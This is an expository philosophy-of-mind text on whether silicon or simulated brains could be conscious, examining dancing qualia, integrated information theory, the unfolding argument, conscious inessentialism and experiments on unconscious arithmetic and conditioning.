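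We can divide the series between you and the silicon duplicate into ten equal steps. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other, so there must be two people in the series whose brains differ by at most a tenth and whose experiences differ noticeably. We can suppose that one of them is you and the other is Bill, who has a silicon circuit where you have neurons and sees blue when he looks at an apple.

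Surgeons now install a copy of Bill's circuit in your head as a backup, with a switch that connects either your own circuit or the silicon one to the rest of your brain. While your own circuit is connected, you see a red apple. When someone flips the switch, your brain works just as Bill's does, apart from some neurons that no longer do anything, so you should see a blue apple. If the switch goes back and forth, your experience will alternate between red and blue. But the two circuits do the same job, so the rest of your brain carries on as it would have anyway, and you neither say nor judge that anything has changed.

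Chalmers assumes here that a rational person who is paying attention can notice a large change in their experience. If this were false, he adds, the colours we experience might be changing now without our noticing, because the molecules in our neurons are always changing while the neurons' functions stay the same. He allows that the argument can't exclude a few minor changes, such as a shift between two very similar shades or an unattended shift at the edge of the visual field.

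van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, object that Chalmers confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. Two physical systems take turns in the thought experiment, one containing the neural circuit and the other the silicon one. Their experiences differ, but it doesn't follow that either system experiences the difference. You don't experience the difference between your own headache and a neighbour's. Talk of colours dancing "before my eyes" suggests a single observer who receives first one colour and then the other, and Chalmers gives no argument for this.

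Noticing a change presumably requires remembering what came before. If remembering a colour also uses the circuit that has just changed, then after the switch you may remember the apple as having always looked blue, and so notice no difference.

Chalmers limits the replacement to about a tenth of the brain partly because he accepts that replacing half might create a new person, who wouldn't be expected to notice any change. Van Heuveln and his colleagues answer that we can count persons by their material or by their organisation, and that either choice begs the question. This is a real gap in the argument, but anyone who uses it to defend a difference in experience between silicon and neurons has to accept that an alert person's experience could switch from red to blue repeatedly without the person ever being able to tell. According to Mogensen, Chalmers now considers the fading argument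 the stronger of the two.

If either argument works, it shows that the right organisation is enough for experience under our laws of nature. Chalmers calls this view nonreductive functionalism, because it doesn't require experience to be *identical* with any organisation. Both physicalists and dualists can accept it. The arguments can't rule out zombies, because they start from the fact that people with brains are conscious in our world.

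### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) gives a reason to expect some functional duplicates to lack experience. The theory starts from axioms about what experience is like and derives conditions that a physical system must meet to have it. Roughly, the system's parts must constrain one another so that the whole has causal powers that the parts lack separately. A quantity called Φ (phi), measured in ibits, expresses how far a system meets this condition. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) compares two networks. One carries signals almost entirely in one direction and has a Φ of 0.48, while the other is a lattice full of loops and has a Φ of 11,452. A purely feedforward network, in which no signal ever loops back, has a Φ of zero, so according to IIT it has no experience.

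IIT doesn't require consciousness to be biological. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to that of a natural brain would be conscious as we are. So IIT may agree with Chalmers about Robot, depending on how the chips work inside. They disagree most clearly about an ordinary computer running a simulation of your brain. Chalmers extends his argument to a single clerk who does the work of every neuron in turn and keeps written records of their states. He thinks the whole system has experiences if the marks on paper preserve the brain's causal organisation. According to IIT, whether the computer is conscious depends on how its physical parts, such as its transistors, affect one another.

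*Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes a small integrated system of four logic gates. A simple computer built from 117 gates can simulate it perfectly, but the computer as a whole has no integrated information. It breaks up into small fragments whose causal structure is unrelated to that of the four-gate system. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) argues that this result holds whatever the simulated system does. A computer could therefore simulate our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without having our experiences.

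Campero and colleagues argue that the simulation's Φ is low at every level of description, because the simulated neurons affect one another only through shared components such as a serial processor. This answers a question Chalmers has raised about whether the simulation would inherit the brain's Φ, since under IIT we consider a system at every level and use the one where Φ is highest.

*Consciousness* (2014) compares a simulated brain to a simulated star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer. The comparison is evidence against consciousness in a simulated brain only if experience is like gravity. Functionalists think experience is more like addition, which a simulated pocket calculator really does perform.

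The meaning of "functionally equivalent" also matters. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three systems, each with three units, that switch on an output after counting eight inputs. They go through equivalent cycles of overall states, but their units are connected differently. One has a Φ of 21.01 ibits and another has 3.64. If we describe each system as a single component with eight possible states, they have the same organisation, and Chalmers's principle seems to imply that they have the same experiences, if they have any. But if we count each unit as a component, their organisation differs and the principle doesn't apply. Chalmers requires only a level of detail fine enough to determine behaviour, which leaves open which description to use.

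*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses a thought experiment about gradual neuron replacement to criticise the anti-functionalism of integrated information theory (IIT). If a computer gradually took over the work of your neurons, Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, should eventually collapse, although you would go on describing your experiences as before. Defenders of IIT then have to accept that your consciousness would either fade or suddenly disappear, and explain why your reports would no longer be reliable.

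### Rewriting a loop as a chain

A second objection to IIT is that no experiment could support it. It depends on a fact about networks that a very small example can illustrate. Take two units, A and B, each of which is either on or off. A comes on if, at the previous step, either the input or B was on. B copies whatever A was doing at the previous step, and its state is the network's output. If the input comes on once and then stays off, the signal bounces between the two units:

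| Step | Input | A | B (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | Off |
| 3 | Off | Off | On |
| 4 | Off | On | Off |
| 5 | Off | Off | On |

To unfold this network, we use a new pair of units for each of the five steps, from A1 and B1 to A5 and B5. Each pair connects only to the next. For example, A3 responds to B2 and to the input at step 2, while B3 copies A2 and gives the output at step 3. The unfolded network produces the same outputs as the original for any inputs over the five steps, but it needs ten units instead of two, and a longer test would need more. According to IIT, the ten-unit network has no integrated information, while the two-unit network has some, at least while the input is off and each unit depends on the other.

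Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, draw on theorems showing that both kinds of network can approximate any input-output function as closely as we like. Their argument runs:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which it ties to what people report.
2. For any network with loops, some feedforward network has the same input-output function, and vice versa.
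3. No experiment can tell two such networks apart without measuring their internal workings.
4. We can't assume in advance that some internal process indicates consciousness, because the brain basis of consciousness is what we are trying to discover.
5. So if feedforward networks can be conscious, IIT is false, and if they can't, nobody can test it.

Doerig and colleagues imagine replacing the part of someone's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that gives the same outputs. The person still says that the drizzle of the rain is music to their ears. Integrated information theory (IIT) implies that their experience of sound has changed or gone, but nothing they say or do could confirm this. Doerig and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which they add a looped device to a feedforward network and cancel its effect on the output. With the right device, the network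 reports seeing a cat while IIT implies that it is smelling ham.

Supporters of IIT point to studies in which an approximate measure of Φ is low in coma and high when people are awake. Doerig and colleagues explain this differently. Loops save space and energy, so a brain with limited space will use them for complicated work, and in people such work tends to go with consciousness. Φ could then be a useful sign of consciousness in humans even if consciousness does not consist in Φ.

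### Replies to the unfolding argument

Defenders of IIT accept that the two networks behave identically. *What we are is more than what we do* concludes that consciousness is a matter of being, not doing, so we can't detect it by functional criteria alone. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a blog post, summarises the reply that we may use what we know about a human's internal workings when we compare the human with a black box. Another reply rejects the fourth premise. On this view, researchers can compare brain activity with reports in ordinary people, choose the theory that best explains the match, and then apply it to strange systems whose reports they have no independent reason to trust.

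Scientists usually extend theories this way to cases they can't check, so the charge that IIT is unscientific is too strong. But the difficulty remains, because a rival theory might fit the evidence from ordinary people equally well and differ from IIT on whether the unfolded network is conscious.

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the difficulty affects nearly every theory. A theory predicts someone's experience from data about the inside of their head, and an experimenter infers it from what they say or do. If the internal data can vary while the reports stay the same, then for every possible report there is a system for which the prediction and the inference differ. Either all the inferences are wrong or the theory is. If the prediction instead depends strictly on the reports, it can never differ from the inference, so the theory is unfalsifiable.

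Doerig and colleagues had exempted functionalist theories such as global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once. They show that a feedforward network can also broadcast information in this way. Kleiner and Hoel reply that a Turing machine could give the same reports with completely different internal workings, so any theory that bases its predictions on them has the same problem. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) applies this argument to computational theories by replacing a program with the shortest program that computes the same function. If this changes a theory's predictions, the theory conflicts with the unchanged behaviour, and if such replacements never change them, the theory is trivial.

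Chalmers's principle is open to the same objection. An unfolded brain would behave as you do but have different components and connections, so it might be only a behavioural duplicate of you. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on organisation at the level of neurons can agree with Tononi that the unfolded brain feels nothing, but will have the same trouble proving it.

### Digital duplicates

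Computational functionalists hold that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Campero and colleagues point out that performing the right computations can mean producing the right output for each input or using the right method to produce it. For example, two programs can sort the same list correctly by different methods. They also collect fourteen objections to consciousness in digital computers, some of which don't challenge computational functionalism. Someone might accept computational functionalism but deny that a digital computer could perform the brain's computations, because they think those computations are essentially analogue.

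Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* defines biological naturalism as the claim that consciousness requires a living, organic substrate. Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* is the main recent statement of this position. Klatzmann and Doerig's *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) distinguishes two views that biological naturalists may hold. The first is that a machine could process information exactly as a brain does and still lack experience because it isn't alive. The second is that living tissue can process information in ways that nothing else can.

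Klatzmann and Doerig argue that nobody could test the claim that being alive matters in itself for consciousness, for much the same reason as in the unfolding argument. When researchers used electrodes implanted in a blind patient's visual cortex, the patient reported seeing simple shapes or flashes. If living material matters regardless of what it does, we could never rule out that such an implant produces the reports without the experiences.

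The claim about special abilities is testable, but its defenders have to show both that only living things have the ability and that consciousness needs it. A neuron's state varies continuously, for instance, while digital computers work in discrete steps, and in a chaotic system tiny differences can grow large. Yet computers model the weather, which is chaotic, well enough to capture how hurricanes form. Evidence also links consciousness to how neurons combine signals in their branches, but nobody has shown that a machine couldn't do the same. If consciousness turned out to need a kind of processing that only living things can do, computational functionalism and biological naturalism could both be true.

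Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, argue from idealism, the view that experience is fundamental and the physical world is how it appears. On their version, which they call biological idealism, a living body that maintains itself is what a separate conscious subject looks like from outside. A chip can copy a neuron's signals but isn't part of any such subject. They therefore accept that experience would fade during neuron replacement while behaviour stayed the same. The patient's thoughts might seem more and more mechanical or foreign, until only "a speaking automaton" was left.

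| Position | A brain with a chip in place of every neuron | An ordinary computer simulating a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational invariance | Conscious | Conscious, if it preserves the brain's causal organisation |
| Integrated information theory | Conscious, if its physical causal structure is close enough to a brain's | Not conscious as a whole |
| Biological naturalism, if living material matters in itself | Not conscious | Not conscious |
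| Biological naturalism, if living tissue has unique abilities | Could not do everything a brain does | Could not do everything a brain does |
| Biological idealism | Not conscious | Not conscious |

Bekkers and Ciaunica's description of the patient has the same problem as Searle's. If the patient thinks that his thoughts have become foreign, something in him must be thinking this, and his functional organisation includes nothing that could. They offer some evidence from artificial limbs, which they call a mild analogue. Between 90% and 98% of amputees feel a vivid phantom limb, and people who use artificial limbs say that the limbs feel unnatural at first. But these people notice the difference and talk about it, whereas a patient with perfect replacement neurons would report no difference. An artificial limb also doesn't send the nervous system the signals that the old one did.

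Chalmers thinks someone could in principle install the backup circuit in his head and flip the switch. He already knows he would say that the apple looked red throughout. He expects that this would strengthen his belief in organisational invariance and that others would find the evidence hard to dispute. But he would say the same if his colour experience were changing with the switch, so we can't use his report to decide which view is right unless we already trust it.

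## Whether every intelligent activity could be done without experience

Someone can doubt that zombies are possible and still think that something without experience could play chess or translate a letter. Owen Flanagan calls the general version of this idea conscious inessentialism. In his 1992 definition, which *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness* quotes, it is the view that any intelligent activity in any cognitive domain, even if we do it consciously, "can in principle be done without these conscious accompaniments."

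A 1991 version, which Moody (1994) quotes in *Conversations with Zombies*, covers any "mental activity". Feeling a pain is presumably a mental activity, and nobody could feel a pain without experience, so the later version is easier to defend.

### Dispensable and idle

People often confuse conscious inessentialism with three other claims. The table applies all four to mental arithmetic, starting with Flanagan's.

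| Claim | Applied to adding 8 and 7 |
|---|---|
| Some system could do the task without experience | A machine with no experience could add 8 and 7 |
| Humans could do the task without experience | A person could add 8 and 7 with no experience of the numbers or of adding them |
| One system could do all such tasks without experience | A single being with no experience could add 8 and 7, hold a conversation, plan a holiday and do everything else we do |
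| Experience does nothing in us | When a person consciously adds 8 and 7, the experience has no influence on the answer |

Flanagan's definition applies to each activity separately and allows a different system for each. There might be a system without experience for every task but none that could do them all, just as every lock may have a key without one key opening every lock.

Even if every intelligent activity could be done without experience, experience might still play a causal role in us. Blood can circulate without a heart, because a mechanical pump can replace it. But the heart was pumping blood until surgeons replaced it, and the patient would have died if they had removed it without a replacement. Similarly, experience might contribute to every sum that people do, even if arithmetic can be done without it. Flanagan and Polger make the same distinction when they say that consciousness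 could be essential to *our* kind of intelligent life without being essential to highly intelligent life in general.

A by-product can also be unavoidable even though it contributes nothing to the process that produces it. A car's engine can't run without giving off waste heat, although that heat doesn't turn the wheels. An epiphenomenalist could argue that perhaps a law of nature similarly ensures that any brain that adds numbers as ours does also produces experience, even though the experience doesn't affect the answer.

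The words "in principle" don't specify which kind of possibility Flanagan means. He and Polger argue that neither logic nor the laws of nature rule out creatures that are functionally equivalent to us but have no experience. Chalmers disagrees about the laws of nature, because he thinks anything with our functional organisation would in fact be conscious. He could still accept conscious inessentialism for single tasks, since a system organised differently might get the same results as we do.

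A machine's abilities are an example of intelligence without experience only for someone who already has grounds to deny that the machine has experience. Flanagan and Polger's claim that computers show that learning without awareness is possible therefore depends on such grounds. Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, imagine a chatbot called Z that excels at every language test anyone could devise, "seemingly without subjective experience". They assume without argument that Z has no experience, so that they can ask whether it understands anything. Someone who believes that experience requires living tissue has a reason to accept this assumption, but someone who thinks that nothing could pass every test without being conscious will conclude that Z is conscious. Arithmetic on a pocket calculator is a safer example, because hardly anyone thinks that a calculator has experiences,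 but our confidence comes from what we believe about calculators rather than from their correct answers.

### Could zombies invent talk of consciousness?

Todd Moody looks for an exception to conscious inessentialism in the way people talk. He imagines a planet much like ours whose inhabitants behave very much as we do but have no experience. He accepts that a zombie who grew up among us could learn to talk about dreams and consciousness. But he argues that a whole world of zombies could never have invented this talk. His argument goes roughly as follows:

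1. If conscious inessentialism is true, a world of zombies could evolve, and we could never tell from their behaviour that they were zombies.
2. Zombies who evolved without us would not have our concepts of experience, and we could discover this by talking to them.
3. So conscious inessentialism is false, at least for cultures as a whole.

Moody supports the second step with examples. Zombies might wake up with apparent memories that fit nothing else they remembered, and call this "dreaming". They would easily follow Dennett's argument that dreams may be nothing more than coming to seem to remember things, but they would be baffled by his opponents' claim that dreams are experiences. They also couldn't make sense of the inverted spectrum, because it requires an idea of "internal seeing". Moody compares this with scenes in the *Terminator* films that show the world through a robot's eyes,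 with figures for distance and speed along the bottom of the picture. We understand these scenes because we can imagine looking at the figures while also looking at the world. He thinks this idea would mean nothing to a zombie.

Flanagan and Polger reject both premises. They point out that conscious inessentialism is a claim about what could be done without experience, and doesn't imply that nobody could detect its absence. They also describe how zombies might come to use our words. Zombies notice that their neighbours sometimes walk into trees, so they invent a warning cry. Later they need a word for having one's light receptors pointed the right way, and settle on "seeing". At night they recharge, and their speech centres sometimes stay active. In the morning they report what these centres produced, and call the reports "dreams". The reports might be useful, for example as a sign of how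 well someone had recharged.

Such zombies could also have philosophical problems. One of them might wonder whether her neighbours' speech centres are really active at night, or whether the neighbours just say strange things when they wake up, which is close to our problem of other minds. Flanagan and Polger still think zombies are highly unlikely to develop this vocabulary, but Moody's argument requires this to be impossible.

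Moody's argument is also weakened by his not saying how physically similar his zombies are to us. If they and their surroundings were exact physical copies of us and ours, and causal closure held, they would make the same sounds as we do, including the sounds our ancestors made when they first talked about dreams. (Why beings without experience would talk this way is a separate puzzle.) If the zombies' brains differ from ours, that difference might explain why they lack some of our words. To attribute this to their lack of experience, Moody has to assume that experience influenced what our ancestors said, which epiphenomenalists deny.

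### What advantage could experience give?

If intelligent creatures could manage without experience, it is unclear why evolution produced creatures that have it. Flanagan and Polger call this the hardest problem in the study of consciousness and find every proposed answer inadequate. Pain is supposed to keep us from harm, but heat sensors wired directly to the muscles could do that. Lust is supposed to make us reproduce, but male luna moths fly for miles towards a female's chemical signals, and it is unclear why an experienced smell would guide them better than an unconscious detector. Others suggest that consciousness passes only the most important information to the brain's control centre. Flanagan and Polger reply that this explains why the centre receives so little information but not why the information is conscious. In *The Evolutionary Functions of Consciousness*, a more recent introduction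 to a collection of papers, Fitch, Allen and Roskies raise the same question and call it central.

Flanagan and Polger's objections show that something other than experience could have done the job, as conscious inessentialism would lead us to expect, but not that experience gave our ancestors no advantage. A biologist can explain why animals have hearts by showing that animals with hearts did better than the rivals that actually existed, without proving that no other pump could circulate blood. Flanagan and Polger themselves suspect that consciousness helps humans to learn. Psychologists have looked for such effects by testing what people can do with information they aren't conscious of.

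### Hidden sentences and hidden sums

The psychologist Ran Hassin has defended what he calls the "Yes It Can" principle, that unconscious processes can perform the same basic functions as conscious ones. *Definitely maybe* explains that reading and difficult arithmetic would be a particularly strong test of this principle, because critics expect such activities to require consciousness.

Hassin was the senior author of the best-known test, reported in *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously* (Sklar, Levy and colleagues, 2012). The researchers showed words or numbers to one eye and rapidly changing coloured patterns to the other, a technique called continuous flash suppression. The patterns dominate what the person sees, and can keep the words or numbers out of awareness for a second or two.

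In the first reading experiment, 31 people pressed a key as soon as any part of a hidden phrase became visible. Phrases that made no sense, such as "I ironed coffee", became visible after 939 milliseconds on average, and sensible ones such as "I ironed clothes" after 959. None of the words is odd by itself, so Sklar and colleagues concluded that people had unconsciously combined their meanings. A second experiment, with phrases like "the bench ate a zebra", found a difference of 49 milliseconds. But Rabagliati, Moors and Heyman report in *Can Item Effects Explain Away the Evidence for Unconscious Sound Symbolism?* (2020) that a 2018 attempt to repeat the result consistently failed to find any effect of the meaning of words or phrases on how soon they became visible.

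Sklar and colleagues hid a sum such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" for about two seconds, then showed people a number to read aloud. People read it slightly faster when it was the answer to the hidden sum. This happened for subtraction but, surprisingly, not for addition. A second experiment with shorter times had the same result. In another experiment, they hid simpler additions before asking people to judge whether a visible sum was correct. People made mistakes 3.2% of the time when the two sums had the same answer and 4.4% when they didn't.

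The main dispute is whether the participants were really unaware of the sums. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) re-examined the first subtraction experiment. After that experiment, Sklar and colleagues had shown the participants hidden sums again and asked whether the first digit was odd or even. Of 42 people, 34 scored above the 50% expected from guessing. Sklar and colleagues excluded 25 people who had scored significantly above chance or said they had noticed something, and drew their conclusion from the other 17.

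Discarding people who score well on an awareness test can still leave some aware people in the sample, because scores depend partly on luck. Some people who can see a little of the sums will have a bad run and score like people who see nothing. This is an example of regression to the mean. *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection*, by Shanks and others, illustrates it with 50 simulated people whose true accuracy averages 60%. Once random error is added, 18 of them score below 50%, but 14 of those 18 have a true accuracy above 50%. If these people then responded faster to the right answers, it would be a mistake to call the effect unconscious.

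Shanks also simulated the subtraction experiment on the assumption that nobody could benefit from a sum without being aware of it, and the "unaware" group still appeared to benefit. In the real data, the eight people who scored at or below chance showed no reliable benefit, though eight is too few to conclude much. Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin replied in 2021 that Shanks had exaggerated the danger and that their awareness tests were highly reliable. Reliability matters here because a more accurate test misclassifies fewer aware people as unaware.

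Other checks have had mixed results. Pieter Moors told Retraction Watch (*Can we do math unconsciously?*, 2017) that he and Guido Hesselmann had reanalysed the original data and found much weaker evidence than they had expected. Andrew Karpinski and colleagues repeated the arithmetic experiment with 94 people and at first reported unconscious addition but not subtraction, the reverse of the original result. They retracted that paper because of a coding error, and their later version reported a weak effect for subtraction.

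The most careful replication is of a related experiment from 2012, in which François Ric and Dominique Muller hid an instruction as well as the numbers. They reported that people shown a hidden "add" and then a hidden 2 and 3 responded faster to a visible 5. Tal and Mudrik (2024), in *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, published their plan before collecting any data and used three times as many trials. In their first experiment, they set the display separately for each person and asked after every trial what the person had seen. They had to test 269 people to get usable data from 126. In the second experiment, also with 126 people, they left out the individual settings and the questions after each trial in case these had distracted people. They found no effect in either experiment, and in each the results were six or seven times as likely if there was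 no effect as if there was one.

On trials where people in the second experiment said they had seen nothing, they still identified the instruction 58% of the time and the digits 53% of the time when asked to choose. So they were not completely unaware of the stimuli, but the little information that reached them was not enough to make them add.

Tal and Mudrik conclude that consciousness may be necessary for combining different kinds of information flexibly, but they don't claim that all unconscious arithmetic is impossible. They mention a 2009 study in which people could do one simple operation on a hidden digit but couldn't use the result in a second.

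This evidence is about *humans*, who so far seem unable to do flexible arithmetic without experiencing the numbers. But it doesn't show that experience produces the answer when we add consciously. Hiding a number removes the experience of it, but also weakens the signal in the brain and makes the information less available for use, so, as with blindsight, we can't tell which loss explains the failure. Even if people could solve sums they hadn't experienced, experience might still help when they did experience them.

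### Learning across a gap

Another line of research concerns a simple kind of learning. If a tone regularly comes before a puff of air to the eye, people start to blink when they hear the tone. In delay conditioning the tone is still playing when the puff arrives, while in trace conditioning it stops earlier, so the learner has to connect the two across a gap.

Robert Clark and Larry Squire compared delay and trace conditioning in 1998, in people with and without amnesia. Afterwards they asked 17 questions about how the sounds and the puffs had been related, and classed anyone with 12 or fewer right answers as unaware. Unaware people learned to blink in delay conditioning, but only aware people learned in trace conditioning. *In the Blink of an Eye* gives the usual explanation, that the cerebellum can handle delay conditioning by itself, while the gap between sound and puff in trace conditioning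 also requires working memory.

*Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness* (Gottlieb, 2024) describes a follow-up from 2000. People who had to predict the puff learned across the gap, but people who had to predict their own blinks did not, perhaps because that task drew their attention away from the puff. Contrary evidence came in 2012, when Anat Arzi and colleagues reported trace conditioning in people who were asleep, though a sleeper may still have experiences, as in dreams.

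Clark and Squire also used test scores to identify the unaware people, and Shanks lists their study among those open to his objection. Peter Lovibond and Shanks have argued that nobody has demonstrated unaware conditioning of either kind. The objection mainly affects the result for delay conditioning, because the "unaware" group would appear to learn if it included aware people. It doesn't explain why the unaware group failed to learn across a gap.

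A more basic problem with using these results to study the effects of experience is that "aware" here means knowing that the puff follows the tone. As far as we know, everyone who was awake heard the tone and felt the puff. The people who failed to learn lacked that knowledge, but the experiment doesn't show that they lacked any experience of the tone or the puff.

### The facilitation hypothesis

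In *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (2020), Jonathan Birch proposes the facilitation hypothesis, which holds that consciously perceiving something facilitates a cluster of abilities in relation to it, compared with perceiving it unconsciously. This is weaker than the claim that any of these abilities requires consciousness. In a passage quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *The facilitation hypothesis* (2020), Birch specifies that the comparison holds everything else fixed, such as the stimulus and the difficulty of the task, and that it concerns what happens under the actual laws of nature.

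The facilitation hypothesis is compatible with conscious inessentialism, and even with humans sometimes managing without experience, but it does require experience to have some effect in us. Light plays a similar role in reading. A lamp helps an ordinary reader, even though people can read in dim light, more slowly and with more mistakes, and Braille readers need no light at all.

Birch wants to use the hypothesis to look for consciousness in animals such as bees, which can't tell us what they experience. He looks for demanding abilities, including trace conditioning and quickly reversing what was learned when the rewards change. He doesn't think simpler learning is enough, because a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons can learn to avoid something harmful, and so can a rat's spinal cord disconnected from the brain. He also wants researchers to find out how the more demanding abilities are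 related and whether masking a stimulus disrupts them.

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka proposed unlimited associative learning as one candidate for the cluster. Birch (2020), in *Unlimited associative learning and the origins of consciousness*, presents it as a possible marker of where conscious life began in evolution. An animal with this ability can learn about new combinations of features, such as a particular colour with a particular smell. It can also link events separated by a gap in time and build one association on another, such as learning that a light predicts a tone that predicts food. Ginsburg and Jablonka's idea, which they developed with Birch, was that such learning needs a set of capacities that together are enough for consciousness. On the facilitation hypothesis, the abilities are only evidence of consciousness. Gottlieb compares them to the symptoms of a disease, which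 make a diagnosis more likely as they accumulate.

Gottlieb points out that some theorists think consciousness is a by-product of evolution with little or no use, so they would not expect it to facilitate anything. Also, if Phillips is right that people who seem to perceive unconsciously really have faint experiences, there may be no unconscious perception to compare with conscious perception. Gottlieb's main objection is that Birch meant his approach to suit nearly every theory of consciousness, but trace conditioning is clearly evidence of consciousness on only a few of them. The case for treating it as evidence is that it needs attention and information that is widely available in the brain. Someone who separates experience from access can agree that trace conditioning needs both and deny that it is evidence of experience.

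Gottlieb also points out that a conscious perception might cause learning for some reason other than being conscious, such as its strength or the learner's attention to it. The masking experiments don't rule out these other explanations, so they don't support the facilitation hypothesis.

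## Higher-order theories and how little they say consciousness does

Birch's facilitation hypothesis predicts that people can do more with what they perceive consciously than with what they perceive unconsciously. Higher-order theories of consciousness give a reason to expect the difference to be small. On these theories, one brain state carries information about the world and guides behaviour, and it becomes conscious when a second state represents it. Without the second state, the first can still carry that information and guide most of the same behaviour.

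### Being aware of one's own states

A driver lost in thought may stop at a red light without being aware that she sees it. A state of her visual system represents the light and makes her brake. Philosophers call this a first-order state because it is about the world. According to higher-order theories, it would be conscious only if she were also in a higher-order state that represented her as seeing a red light. *Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness* (2025) lists absent-minded driving and blindsight as classic examples of unconscious perception on these theories. The main motivation for higher-order theories is that a mental state doesn't seem to be conscious if the person is not at all aware of being in it. Higher-order theorists call this the transitivity principle.

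Higher-order theories differ on what the higher-order state is. Rosenthal (2008), in *Consciousness and its function*, holds that it is a thought, roughly "I am seeing a red light", which occurs at about the same time as the seeing. The person must not have reached this thought by conscious inference. If a friend persuades you that you are angry, your anger doesn't become conscious just because you now believe you are angry. The higher-order thought is usually unconscious itself, since it would take a further thought about it to make it conscious.

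The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* also covers perceptual theories, which say we are aware of our mental states through something more like an inner sense, and self-representational theories, which say a conscious state represents itself. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau proposes a mechanism at the front of the brain that classifies activity in the sensory areas as either coming from the world or noise. A sensory state becomes conscious when the mechanism classifies it as genuine.

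*phenomenally hot*, a blog post about a seminar that Block taught, explains his distinction between modest and ambitious higher-order theories. A modest theory covers only what it takes for us to be aware of our own states. Block can accept this and still hold that a sensation nobody is aware of has a phenomenal character. On an ambitious theory, there is something it is like to be in a state because of the higher-order state. If only a modest theory is true, we can't infer anything about what experience does from the claim that being conscious adds little to a state.

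### What a thought gains by being conscious

Rosenthal accepts that being awake is useful and that thinking is useful. His question is what a thought or desire gains by being conscious, given that we also have unconscious ones. His main argument runs roughly:

1. Thinking is rational when the contents of our thoughts and desires fit together in the right way.
2. Thoughts and desires cause one another, and cause actions, in ways that reflect their contents.
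3. A thought or desire has its content whether or not it is conscious.
4. So unconscious thoughts and desires can do the same rational work, and being conscious adds little.

For example, the belief that there is no milk and the desire for milky tea can together cause someone to go to the shop, and they have this effect because of what they are about.

The premises are compatible with consciousness having a larger benefit than Rosenthal allows. Two thoughts with the same content might differ in how many other processes they can influence. If conscious thoughts are more widely available, as global workspace theories hold, they could combine with more of what a person knows. Rosenthal answers that solutions to problems often "just come to us", and that unconscious thinking best explains how we reached them. That shows that unconscious thinking sometimes solves problems, but not that it does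 so as well as conscious thinking.

Edmund Rolls suggested a more specific benefit. He argued that finding the faulty step in a long chain of reasoning requires higher-order thoughts about each step. Rosenthal replies that a faulty step will usually clash with the person's other beliefs, and that this clash is enough to locate it. He accepts that people work out sums more efficiently when they do so consciously. But we learn the rules of arithmetic by putting them into words, and on his theory putting a thought into words also makes it conscious, so the words could explain both the efficiency and the consciousness.

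Rosenthal also appeals to Benjamin Libet's experiments, in which the brain activity leading to a simple movement began before the time people gave for their conscious decision to move. He takes this activity to be the decision itself, which he thinks becomes conscious only after it has begun to cause the movement. The timing alone doesn't establish this, because the early activity might be preparation for a later decision.

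If being conscious does so little for a thought, we need another explanation of why so many of our thoughts are conscious. Rosenthal suggests that our ancestors first came to think of thoughts as the inner causes of what people say. They then began to infer their own thoughts from their own words and behaviour. With practice the inference became automatic, and their thoughts became conscious once they were aware of them without noticing any inference. The slower inferences had already brought the social benefits of understanding minds, so this last step added nothing useful. Rosenthal concludes that we have little reason to think that animals without language have conscious thoughts, though he thinks their perceptions are often conscious.

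### An effect without a function

Rosenthal says that the consciousness of a thought may well affect other mental processes, but that these effects are too small or too varied, or make too little difference to the organism's welfare, to amount to a function. Similarly, the sound of a heartbeat can inform a doctor, but hearts don't beat in order to make it. This view differs from epiphenomenalism, on which experiences have no physical effects at all. A physicalist who accepts a higher-order theory will also say that the higher-order state is a brain state, with physical effects like any other.

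In one of Rosenthal's own examples, higher-order thoughts have a noticeable effect. The psychologist Larry Jacoby showed people a word such as "reason" and then asked them to complete "rea–" with any *other* word. People who saw the word consciously mostly managed this. When Jacoby presented it too briefly for them to see it consciously, or distracted them, they tended to complete the stem with the word they were supposed to avoid. Rosenthal explains that the instruction was to avoid words they had seen, so it took effect mainly when they had a higher-order thought that they had seen the word. On this explanation, having the thought changes what people write. Rosenthal can reply that we rarely receive instructions about our own mental states, but anyone who often needs to know whether they saw something or only guessed would benefit from such thoughts.

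Rosenthal's argument covers only thoughts, desires and intentions. He leaves aside Weiskrantz's proposal that we can think flexibly about what we perceive only if we perceive it consciously. To test whether awareness helps with perception, researchers have looked for conditions in which people perform equally well but differ in how aware they are.

### Squares and diamonds

In *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, Lau and Passingham (2006) flashed a square or a diamond and followed it with a mask, a larger figure that fitted around the shape's edges. People said which shape had appeared, and then whether they had seen it or guessed. With this kind of mask, accuracy falls and then rises again as the delay between shape and mask grows, so two delays can produce the same accuracy. At delays of 33 and 100 milliseconds people identified the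 shape about equally well, but at 33 they more often said they had guessed. The paper calls this relative blindsight.

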